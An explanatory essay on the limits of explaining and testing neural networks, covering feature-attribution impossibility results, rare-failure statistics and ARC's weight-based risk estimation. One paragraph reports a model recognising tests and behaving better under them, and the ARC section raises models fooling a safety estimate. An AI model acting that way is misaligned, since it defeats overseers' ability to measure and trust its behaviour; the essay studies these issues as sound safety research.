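LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps are feature attribution methods, which give each part of the input a score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for many such methods, two models can behave in opposite ways near an input and still get the same attribution. The result covers methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and whose scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of each model's scores. Shapley values have both properties.

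When a model has only one input and the baseline is the average applicant, that input's Shapley value is the model's output for this applicant minus its average output. Suppose two models use only income, and both give her a 90% probability of rejection and an average applicant 50%. Income's Shapley value is 40 percentage points in both, but a small pay rise might lower her probability of rejection in one model and raise it in the other. Someone who knows only the Shapley value can do no better than guess which model she faces.

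Someone who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would change a model's decision can submit the form again with that income. For a specific question like this, a second run is more useful than any attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues' proof uses complicated models, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attribution can also fail for very simple functions if some inputs are correlated. Its partial solution is to score groups of inputs together.

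*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof about ranking inputs by importance. Suppose income and rent rise and fall together in the bank's data, and there are two equally accurate networks. One may rely more on income and the other more on rent. No ranking can put every pair of inputs in order, be true of each network and stay the same for both. Having many good models to choose from helps Rudin find a readable one, but it also makes explanations less stable. If the bank retrains its network, an applicant could get a different main reason for the same decision. Rudin's answer is to study the whole Rashomon set to find which inputs matter in every good model.

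### What tests miss

A network's test results apply only to inputs like those in the test, much as regulators approve a drug for particular patients and conditions. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the images, which indicated the type of machine. Such a network could pass every test in one hospital and fail when the hospital bought new machines. She adds that even an explanation made from outside would have revealed the problem.

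The bank also can't observe some of its mistakes. It learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but it never finds out whether those it rejected would have. A good repayment record among its customers is therefore weak evidence that it treats rejected applicants fairly.

Testing can miss rare failures even when the test inputs are typical of real use. If a chatbot passes 10,000 random tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, testers would need about three billion tests without a failure. Moore's theorem also implies that however many tests a machine passes, it could behave differently afterwards.

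More tests don't help if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Anthropic's tests. This is probably the most serious objection to relying on tests alone, because Anthropic's researchers had to change the model's activations to expose the problem, and additional ordinary tests might still have missed it.

### Estimating rare failures from the weights

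The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, hopes to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically without having to see it fail. A small example shows why this might be possible. The neuron

ReLU(x1 + x2 + … + x30 − 29)

is active only if all 30 of its on-off inputs are on. If each is on half the time, independently of the others, this happens about once in a billion cases. Someone who tried ten million random inputs would have a 99% chance of never seeing it. Someone who read the weights could calculate the rate, (½)³⁰, without running the neuron once.

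Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives a personal account of how ARC would do this for a powerful AI:

1. Watch the model during training and detect structure as it appears in the weights.
2. Use this structure to improve a program that estimates the model's behaviour from its weights.
3. Combine the program with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and estimate the probability of a catastrophe.
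4. Train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

The estimating program must never rely on unseen behaviour resembling observed behaviour, even for a single part of the model. Checking neurons one by one wouldn't be enough, because deception would come from how they interact. Winer therefore wants to divide the calculation into simple, independent pieces that can't combine to cause harm.

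So far, ARC has an algorithm for networks with wide layers and random weights. It estimates their average output on random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that random ones lack. Chatbots also receive text from people rather than random numbers. Winer says ARC still needs tools for both problems and a mathematically precise definition of good behaviour. Step 4 also creates a new risk, since training could teach the model to fool the estimate rather than to be safer, so Winer says the estimate would have to withstand this.

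If the plan worked, it would solve the problem of models that recognise tests, because the estimate wouldn't depend on how a model behaves during a test. The idea is promising, but nobody can yet apply it to a language model.

### Opaque networks in science

Opacity may do little harm if scientists have another way to check the result. The philosopher Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that scientists can use a network to find an idea and then justify it without the network. The mathematicians who used a network to study knots did this. Their first conjecture failed for some unusual knots, so they corrected it and proved the new version, and the proof doesn't rely on the network.

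Duede's other example is a network that predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. If one place had an aftershock and another didn't, the network gave the first a higher score 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the best existing theory. Its predictions looked quite different from the theory's, so the researchers compared them with known physical quantities. Three quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions, though geophysicists had not considered them relevant. Any theory built on these quantities can be tested against earthquakes directly. Rudin could cite this case too, because Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo later matched the network's score with a two-parameter formula, while the network had more than 13,000 parameters.

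Duede's argument doesn't apply when the network's output is itself the finding, such as a predicted protein shape. It also doesn't apply to the bank, because the rejection is the final product.

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that even using a model to understand the world depends less on how readable the model is than on evidence connecting it to the world. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, people move house if fewer than 30% of their neighbours are like them, and the neighbourhoods end up segregated. Anyone can work through the model with coins on a chessboard. But researchers couldn't use it to explain segregation in real cities until they had evidence that such preferences influence where people live.

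Astronomers who photograph black holes are considering opaque methods because they collect data faster than they can analyse it. An image published in 2025, for example, used observations from 2021. Doboszewski and Elder propose conditions for trusting such a method. Its training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers should track any bias it introduces. They should first try it on objects already studied by other means. For anything new, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

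In one example, more than 11,000 volunteers searched images from the Hubble telescope's archive for asteroid trails, and a network trained on their findings then picked out 2,487 more possible trails. Scientists checked these and confirmed 1,701. Nearly a third of the network's picks were wrong or doubtful, but this did little harm because people examined every one.

A network trained on one set of simulations learned to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, with an error of up to 10%. It failed completely on galaxies from a different set, and because it was opaque, researchers couldn't easily find out what it had learned.

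Doboszewski and Elder think opacity is already a problem in modelling Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, although the models are ordinary physics simulations, not neural networks. Astronomers checked the simulations against 11 facts from observations, and none matched all 11. The physics might be incomplete, one of the measurements might be wrong, or the numerical methods might be at fault. The comparison shows that something is wrong, but astronomers will have to look inside the simulations to find the cause.
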